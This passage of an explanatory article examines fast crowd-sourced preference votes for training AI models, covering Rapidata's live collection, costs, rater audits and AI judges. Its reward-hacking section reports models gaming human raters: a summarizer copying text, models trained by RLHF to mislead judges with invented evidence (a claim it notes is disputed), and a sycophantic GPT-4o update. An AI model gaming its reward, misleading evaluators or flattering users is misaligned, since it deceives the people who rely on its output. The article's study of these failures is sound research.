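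The summarizers had mostly learned to copy. The live model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. They liked copying so much that they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

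Copying had an advantage in accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the live model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

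They gave three reasons why live collection had been hard:

- **Software:** labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all ran together, so a bug in one part broke the whole run.
- **Debugging:** the researchers could not easily change one part and test it alone, and often had to switch live collection off to find a fault.
- **Quality control:** by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

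Gold tasks also became easier to recognize as training went on. Scale had made them from the original model's outputs, so they looked just like the real tasks at first but stood out more as the model changed. An app platform that reuses old gold tasks in a live run would have the same problem.

In one unattended run, a bug reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings while its text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run.

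The same bug would be worse on an app platform, where some raters seem to be minors. Rapidata can hold an ordinary job for manual review, but its documentation doesn't describe such a step for live collection. A developer should filter outputs automatically before raters see them, and stop the run if the filter starts rejecting many of them.

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, switched to large batches a year later. They also supervised labelers closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The two papers' agreement figures need some adjustment, because the first study's labelers chose among four summaries and the second study's between two:

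| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, live | 2020, batches |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 25% | 50% |
| Between researchers | 61% | 73% |
| Between researchers and labelers | 38% | 77% |
| Between researchers and labelers, corrected for chance | 17% | 54% |

The last row shows agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance. On that scale, agreement between researchers hardly changed (48% and 46%), while their agreement with labelers tripled. The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix lists that figure as the agreement between two labelers.

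The new summarizers were also much better. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on written summaries. The dataset had 64,832 comparisons, about as many as the 60,000 labels from 2019, so the improvement didn't come from having far more labels.

Batching can't explain all of the improvement, though. The 2020 models were larger, and they had been trained on written summaries before the feedback began. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that training on summaries first cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news.

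Stiennon and colleagues report that their supervised labeling took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of the researchers' own time. A developer who uses app votes can easily copy the batches but not the chat room, since most raters answer only a few questions. The developer has to rely on a narrower question and better gold tasks instead.

### How Rapidata's live collection works

Rapidata offers live collection through what it calls ranking flows. According to Rapidata's *Ranking Flows*, the developer opens a flow with one question, such as "Which image looks better?" The training program then submits small groups of outputs, for example eight images made from one prompt. People compare the images two at a time, and the program receives a score for each image and a table of how often each image beat each of the others.

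By default, Rapidata aims for 100 votes per group. Eight images form 28 possible pairs, so each pair gets an average of between three and four votes. The developer can set a time limit of 60 seconds or more and a minimum number of votes. A group can finish before the limit, but if time runs out before it reaches the minimum, Rapidata marks it incomplete and still returns the votes it has.

The scores are Bradley-Terry strengths on a scale like chess Elo ratings, starting at 1200. In Rapidata's example, the top two images score 1243 and 1102. If the scale follows the usual Elo rule, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the higher-scoring image would win 69% of votes between them. Multiplying the 141-point lead by $\ln(10)/400$ gives a reward gap of 0.81.

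Rapidata advises developers to "preheat" the system about five minutes before they need fast answers. Rapidata's *Distributed Training* explains how hundreds or thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the training) can submit outputs. One program logs in and shares its access token with the others through a file, because the login server would reject many of them if they all logged in at once.

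Developers have less control over who answers in a flow than in an ordinary job. The function that creates a flow accepts a set of gold tasks, but Rapidata lists no option for choosing an audience. The mix of raters probably changes over the day as people in different countries wake up, so a model that trains around the clock may get feedback from different populations at different steps.

The company's sample training code also needs changes before use. The company says on its website that the training loop never waits for people, but the function that fetches the final scores waits until a group is finished or its time runs out (five minutes in the sample). The code trains on a table of wins that it reads before this wait, so the table would contain few votes or none. The code also passes the step number as context, so raters would see that number beside the images, where they might expect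 the prompt.

### What 8,000 votes a minute can judge

At 10 votes per pair, 8,000 votes per minute cover 800 pairs, or 1,600 outputs if each appears in only one pair. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, which are small by current standards, used 512 outputs per step for summarization and 1,024 for the style tasks, and each run used 2 million outputs.

| What people judge | Votes | Time at 8,000 a minute | Cost at $4 per 1,000 |
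|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 512 outputs, in 256 pairs | 2,560 | 19 seconds | $10 |
| One step of 1,024 outputs, in 512 pairs | 5,120 | 38 seconds | $20 |
| One step of 1,024 outputs, in 128 groups of eight with every pair compared | 35,840 | 4.5 minutes | $143 |
| A whole run of 2 million outputs, in pairs | 10 million | 21 hours | $40,000 |
| 60,000 pairs to train a reward model | 600,000 | 75 minutes | $2,400 |

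People can judge every output in a small run, but this takes nearly 17 times as many votes as training a reward model on 60,000 pairs. At 2,300 votes a minute, about the rate Rapidata's largest quoted customer orders, collecting them would take three days instead of 21 hours.

Rapidata's *Replace the reward model with real humans* argues for using people directly instead of a reward model, which only approximates what they would say. A reward model is an approximation, but it also combines evidence from thousands of similar pairs. Ten votes on a single pair are noisy, and they can't be reused to score the next image. A developer would usually do better to use the votes to keep a reward model up to date.

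Waiting for votes is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. A run of 2 million outputs, at 1,024 per step, has about 1,950 steps, so a five-minute wait at each would add almost a week. The developer can avoid this delay by letting training continue while votes arrive. If a step takes 20 seconds and votes take five minutes, the labels will be 15 steps old when they arrive, which should rarely matter.

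According to Rapidata's *Online RLHF* page, a full training step takes about 3 to 8 seconds. That is plausible for one small group on a preheated system, since a person answers in four or five seconds. But the page also shows 323 groups sharing 6,320 votes a minute, or about 20 votes per group per minute. At that rate, the default 100 votes take five minutes, and the 500 votes in the page's example take 26 minutes.

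### The lunar lander and other evidence from training

Rapidata has published one training experiment in some detail, in *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*. App users watched pairs of short clips from a simple computer game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The company trained a reward model on their choices and used PPO to train an agent to control the spacecraft, following Christiano and colleagues' method. It never used the game's built-in score.

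The experiment started with 500 labels and added 200 after every 500,000 training steps, for a total of 4,300 over 10 million steps. At one vote per label, the labels would cost $17 at the starting price, not counting gold tasks. The experiment collected labels in 20 small batches but used a reward model, so it doesn't test Rapidata's proposal to do without one.

Raters first practiced on seven pairs of clips with known answers. In the sample code, each session starts with one gold task for raters with high scores, or up to three for those with low scores, followed by two real comparisons. The 26-word question asked about speed, tilt, landing on the legs and stopping between the flags, although Rapidata advises asking about one thing at a time.

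By the end, the agent "consistently lands slowly", according to the company. The reward model had learned to reward firing the main engine near the ground, which prevents crashes, and to favor the engine that corrects a sideways push at the start. Both lessons are sensible, which shows that quick votes from strangers can teach a reward model useful things about a simple physical task.

However, the article doesn't report how often the agent landed successfully, and it doesn't compare the agent with one trained on the built-in score or on paid labelers' votes. The game scores every landing, so the company could easily have reported a score. Landing between two flags is also very different from generating images, where "better" is partly a matter of taste.

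There is even less public evidence from larger models. Corkill told VentureBeat that a few clients request votes from inside their training runs, but the article doesn't name them or give results. Rapidata's homepage advertises 24 papers that build on its data and quotes several customers. Rime and Pruna describe testing their models with Rapidata. Uthana says Rapidata also helps it decide what goes into its model, but doesn't say whether the model improved.

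A useful test would train the same model with one-off data, batches and live collection, using the same number of votes each time. Raters who supplied none of the training votes would then compare the results.

### Can a model hack human votes?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Live human feedback prevents a model from exploiting mistakes that only a reward model makes, but the model can still learn to exploit mistakes that people make. Rapidata and VentureBeat both claim more than this. Rapidata's homepage advertises "A reward you can't hack. Humans." VentureBeat describes the problem as two AI models tricking each other, and says that live human feedback prevents it.

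Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer is the best evidence against the slogan, because its reward model received fresh human labels throughout training. The summarizer still learned to copy from the source text, and the labelers still preferred the copies to human-written summaries. The problem was therefore what the labelers rewarded, and more labels from the same people would have reinforced it. The researchers warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

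*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with seemingly more worrying results. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes per answer, although a typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program.

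After training, people approved more of the models' work, but it was hardly more often correct. The last two columns show how often people accepted work that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
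| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would accept a wrong one half the time. After the models were trained, people accepted wrong answers more than half the time. They spent at least as much time as before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tried.

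These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The other two settings still need a corrected test, so the figures above can't yet be taken as the normal effect of RLHF.

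Even if the figures had held up, they could not show whether fresh votes during training would have caught the misleading answers, because Wen and colleagues trained on reward models and automatic tests, and people judged only the finished work. App users have 25 seconds, and even people with three minutes and a long passage probably would have missed many of these answers.

Other researchers also trace reward hacking to human judgment. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to people usually judging without explicit criteria. The question "Which image looks better?" gives no criteria, so anything that makes an image more appealing can earn reward. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model a proxy for "what looks good to humans" and said that a model soon learns to game it. Replacing the reward model with people would remove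 one source of error but would still reward images for looking good.

Rapidata has a good argument on the narrower point. Suppose the reward model has, by chance, learned to favor snowy backgrounds. The image model starts adding snow to every picture, and the score keeps rising. In the next round, raters compare snowy bicycles with ordinary ones and mostly pick the ordinary ones, so the updated reward model stops favoring snow. The old pairs could not have corrected this, because hardly any of them showed snow. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized summaries are a real example of this kind of error, since the reward model scored them highly even though people could see they were bad.

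Brightness is different because raters really do favor it. Every new round would push the model to make brighter pictures, until they looked washed out and people stopped choosing them. New votes would limit how far the model exaggerates, which old votes can't do. But if most raters still didn't notice the merged wheel, new rounds wouldn't remove it. The developer would have to ask raters a different question, such as "Which bicycle could someone ride?"

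## Checking a fast dataset and choosing the right raters

A developer needs evidence that the first question failed before paying for votes on a different one. An audit can provide that evidence before training starts, when the only loss is the money spent on the votes.

### An audit in six steps

The table below lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The limits in the last column are rules of thumb, and a developer with more at stake could set stricter ones.

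| Check | What to measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right balance | Share of votes for the left-hand output | Either side gets more than 55% |
| Repeated pairs | How often raters repeat their answer to a clear pair with the sides swapped | Fewer than 75% of answers stay the same |
| Split halves | Results from two random halves of the votes | The halves agree on little more than 50% of pairs, or rank different models first |
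| Groups | Results by country, language and age | Weighting the groups to match the intended users reverses the result |
| Surface features | How often the brighter image or longer text wins | It still wins when it has the fault the question asks about |
| Slow sample | Agreement with careful raters on about 385 random pairs | Agreement is over 10 points lower than between careful raters |

The left-right check works only if the order is random or each pair appears equally often in both orders. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked for position bias in a set of science questions whose correct answer always came first. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other question sets where the options were in random order, but some of them may have chosen it because they knew the answer.

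Position bias also varies between studies. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found none when people compared texts. A developer who finds a moderate bias can correct for it in the ranking. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had people compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{q}{q + 1 + \nu\sqrt{q}}, \qquad q = e^{\delta}\,\frac{v_A}{v_B}$$

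Here A is the output shown first, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the strengths, $\delta$ is the advantage of coming first, and $\nu$ reflects how readily raters declare ties. Without ties, $q$ is the odds that A wins. For example, with no ties, strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, and an $e^{\delta}$ of 1.2, the stronger output wins 64% of the time when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. The model recovers the 60% it would win if order had no effect.

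When a pair is repeated, the two responses should switch sides, so that someone who always taps left contradicts themselves every time. If careful raters always repeat their answers and the rest tap at random, a repeat rate of 75% means half the raters are tapping at random. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs this way after a long delay, and annotators' similarity ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical texts, which catch anyone who reports a difference without reading.

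The repeated pairs need a clear winner, because people often change their minds about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answers again three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. Some questions get unstable ratings from everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also point out that repetition can't reveal a misunderstanding, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so both times.

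Rapidata's vote records have no rater ID, so a developer would need the company's help to run this check on app votes. Showing the pairs to new people instead would test only whether the crowd's overall verdict is stable.

Splitting the votes in half and comparing the results shows how much of a result is chance. If 70% of the public prefers one output and the developer divides ten votes into two groups of five, the groups pick the same winner 73% of the time. If raters tap at random, the groups agree 50% of the time. For a ranking, splitting the prompts is better. Ai and colleagues split their source conversations and got reliabilities of 0.975 for ads labeled as sponsored and 0.966 for unlabeled ads, where 1 is perfect. Those figures are for averages for four ad positions, so they are weak evidence about any single pair.

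Even a large ranking can depend on very few votes. MIT News reports that removing a tiny fraction of votes can change which model comes first, and describes a method for finding the most influential ones. A developer who finds such votes should read those comparisons before announcing a winner.

### Different groups, different winners

Age matters particularly because young people were overrepresented in Rapidata's two-million-vote study. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those over 55. All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access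 to samples of this kind, but the finding is plausible.

Suppose people under 35 cast 60% of the votes on two image models but make up 25% of the intended customers. If 60% of the younger voters and 45% of the older voters prefer model A, it gets 54% of the raw votes. Weighting the votes to match the customers lowers its share to 49%, so model B wins.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, note that survey researchers routinely make such corrections and machine-learning researchers typically don't. They also describe a version for training data that copies labels from the underrepresented group until the proportions are right. Copying can't make up for having very few people in a group, because it also copies each person's mistakes. A developer who compares 40 countries at the 5% significance level should also expect about two to look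 unusual by chance.

### Surface features and the slow sample

If brighter images or longer texts usually win, raters may be biased toward them, or those options may be better in other ways. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, but longer answers may have contained more useful information. For images, the developer can separate the two explanations by making a brighter copy of each of 100 pictures and asking people whether they prefer the original or the copy. Ten votes per pair would cost $4.

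If raters choose the brighter copies by a wide margin, the next step is to examine pairs where the brighter bicycle has a merged wheel. If raters still choose that picture when asked "Which bicycle looks more real?", the labels will train the model to make the wrong picture.

The slow sample can reveal biases that the developer hasn't thought to test for. To estimate how often the fast labels match careful judgments, the required number of pairs is:

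$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, $d$ is the margin of error (5 points), and $p$ is the expected agreement. Setting $p$ to 0.5 gives the largest sample that could be needed. If the developer expects 80% agreement, 246 pairs are enough. With $p$ at 0.5, reducing the margin to 3 points raises the sample to 1,068 pairs. The formula assumes a random sample, ideally with one pair per prompt. Separate estimates for five languages would take 385 pairs in each.

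At one minute per comparison, three raters would need about 19 hours in total to each judge 385 pairs. At £9 an hour, the rate Petrova and colleagues paid, that costs £173 before platform fees. The careful raters shouldn't see the fast labels before judging, because people tend to accept a suggested answer.

Agreement of 74% between fast labels and a careful panel may be excellent or poor, depending on how often careful raters agree with each other. If two careful panels agree on 78% of pairs, the fast labels are nearly as good as another panel's. If the panels agree on 95%, something is wrong with the fast labels. The developer should also look at the pairs where the fast and careful raters disagree. If the careful raters chose the dimmer picture in most of them, the fast raters probably share a bias toward brightness.

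Surge AI re-judged 500 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells data labeling, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault, and disagreement alone doesn't show which side was right. Its examples of voters rewarding factual errors are more persuasive than the percentage.

### Finding out what a dataset rewards

A developer can measure brightness and length only after thinking to look for them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies features in text comparisons without a list set in advance.

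Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for a typical pair.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature.

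The last step estimates how each feature affects the vote:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ measures how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included so that the effect of length isn't mistaken for the effect of the feature. The constant $\alpha$ accounts for any overall tendency to favor one side. If $\beta$ is 0.5, raising $z$ by one standard deviation increases A's chance of winning from 50% to 62%.

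The first two steps don't need any votes, so a developer can use them before collection to check that the pairs differ in the qualities that matter. For instance, if every answer in a dataset is equally formal, no number of votes will show whether people prefer informality.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table shows some of the results as changes in an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

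| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
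| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

LMArena voters' dislike of refusals is a safety problem. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe text. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals in such cases, so a developer who combines the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences.

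The sustainability result shows that a feature's description alone may not explain why raters like or dislike it. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves at the political center or left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be why they disfavored responses that mentioned sustainability. Most prompts had nothing to do with the subject, and people seem to have disliked the digression. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

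The features predict votes fairly well, achieving on average about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In a separate check, 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

However, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. A developer could therefore use the method to learn that voters like confident answers, but not that those answers are false. The method also finds only correlations, so the developer would still need a test like the brightened copies to establish the cause. Movva and colleagues worked only with text, and image flaws such as merged bicycle wheels may be harder to capture than text features such as emojis.

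### Testing the trained model with other people and other measures

If the same crowd supplies the training votes and judges the finished model, the crowd's biases can raise the model's score. For example, if the raters favor brighter pictures, the model may learn to make brighter pictures, which the same raters would then prefer in the test.

Movva and colleagues' experiment with LMArena shows how far preference and safety can diverge. They trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of questions that each have one best answer. On the safety questions, the model picked the best answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because it had learned the voters' preference for unsafe answers.

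After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. This was sensible, but it overruled voters' choices rather than correcting labeling errors. A developer who does the same should document it, because the reversed labels no longer record what people preferred.

Something similar happened in a released product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy.

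Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. These ratings weren't pairwise votes, and other changes may have contributed to the problem. Still, users' approval in testing didn't reveal the sycophancy, which a direct measure might have caught.

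For the bicycle model, the developer could ask the original crowd which version it prefers on new prompts, ask a paid panel the same question, and have careful raters count intact bicycles. Suppose the new version wins 58% of the crowd's votes, but the share of intact bicycles falls from 80% to 70%, with 400 images from each version. That drop is more than three standard errors, so the developer shouldn't release the new version, even though the crowd prefers it.

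### Which raters suit which task

The figures below for fast crowds and paid panels come from Rapidata's price list and Teikari's test on simple image questions. Longer tasks cost more.

| Raters | Best for | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crowd | Visible differences and first impressions | From $4 per 1,000 votes | Minutes | Careless taps, and judging by what is easy to see |
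| Paid panel | Longer texts, several questions, chosen demographics | $76 per 1,000 simple answers | About an hour for simple tasks | Relying on surface features, and too few people from some groups |
| Experts | Law, medicine, code and specialist crafts | Highest | Often weeks | Specialist tastes that the public doesn't share |
| Product users | Whether an answer met the user's own need | No fee per vote, but requires a working product | Depends on traffic | Rewarding flattery or unsafe help |
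| AI judges | Clear written criteria and very large volumes | Computing only | Seconds to minutes | Favoring the first or longer option |

Rapidata says it isn't built for long annotation tasks by credentialed specialists, such as medical or legal review. A lawyer therefore needs to check the advice given in answer to the tenant's question about recovering a deposit, and tenants need to say whether they can follow it.

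Experts and the public can disagree about which output is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by trained writers with text from prompted AI models. On writing quality, 28 readers with graduate training in writing favored the human text by odds of roughly eight to one, while 516 college-educated general readers favored the AI text. A publisher of popular fiction might reasonably follow the general readers' preferences, while a literary magazine might follow the experts'.

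That gap depends on the AI as well as the readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the difference between expert and lay judgments of quality shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 when the AI had trained on a particular author's work. Both groups then preferred the AI's writing. The researchers suggest that this training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognize AI text. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison between experts and the crowd after a major model update.

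Cheaper raters often pick the same winner as experts when the difference is large. For *PrefGen* (2025), 50 people on Prolific made 900 image comparisons and favored the same method as the experts had, by wider margins. On charts, *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found that crowdworkers' scores differed from experts' by 0.55 to 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about as much as in earlier studies of this kind.

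AI judges are the cheapest option at scale, but many fail the audit's first two checks. The judges in *PRIMEAPE*, mostly small or older models, kept only 64.8% of their verdicts when the answers switched places. They also chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, more often than people did. In *LLMAdBench*, even the most stable of eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reversed about a quarter of their decisions. The pairs in that test were unusually close because they differed only in the position of an ad, and newer models may do better.

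Image judges have the same problem. In one test in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an unbiased judge. Showing the images in several orders and keeping only unanimous choices left 46% of the prompts, but more than doubled the judge's advantage over random selection. A developer who uses AI judges should do the same and send pairs without a unanimous choice to human raters.

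Human votes can also improve an AI judge. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on part of their human data, and it predicted people's choices in the rest better than any of the eight larger models did. A few thousand votes on the developer's own task may therefore be more useful than a stronger general-purpose judge.

### Sending people only the difficult pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines AI and human labels more systematically. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label.

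The method keeps the AI's label when the reward model strongly agrees with it and automatically reverses the label when the reward model strongly disagrees. People judge the pairs ranked just above the reversed ones, where the AI's labels are also often wrong but the right answer is less clear. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more influence, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Each round uses human labels for about 1% of the full dataset.

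On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained a language model on the results with DPO. The table shows how often it beat its starting version:

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
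| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF matched and even slightly beat full human labeling, but the researchers had already used a reward model to change many of the "human" labels. They trained it on the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. This was meant to remove human errors, but it also removed honest disagreement and left labels that are easy for a reward model to learn. Real raters would be less consistent, so the 6% to 7% figure is probably optimistic. The win rates also came from an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

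The savings from labeling fewer pairs depend on who does the labeling. Collecting ten app votes per pair would cost $6,440 for all of HH-RLHF's roughly 161,000 pairs and $386 for 6% of them, though the dataset's long conversations would suit an app poorly. With experts at a hypothetical $5 per pair, labeling only 6% would lower the cost from $805,000 to $48,300, which easily justifies the extra engineering.

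Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. *The Differential Reasoning Router*, designed for online retail, estimates whether a quick AI answer is enough, whether a slower reasoning model would help, or whether neither is reliable and a person should decide. *Labels or Preferences?* divides a budget between exact labels and cheaper human preferences, and uses AI guesses for the rest. The gains can be small, though. Combining human and AI answers improved accuracy by only 1.1 points on the science questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

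All these methods can miss errors that the AI makes confidently. RLTHF has people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs on which the AI and the reward model agree most strongly, or at most about 160 in HH-RLHF. If both favor long answers, those labels will look reliable, and people will check almost none of them.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) offers a partial solution. It uses an AI judge's probabilities to decide which comparisons most need human labels, but gives every comparison at least a small chance of getting one. The developer can then estimate the error rate among the confident labels instead of assuming it is low.

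When app votes cost less than expert ratings, a developer can collect the votes first and send the pairs with divided votes to experts. The experts should also rate a random sample of the unanimous pairs, because a unanimous vote doesn't show whether all fifteen people checked details such as the wheels or just preferred the brighter picture.
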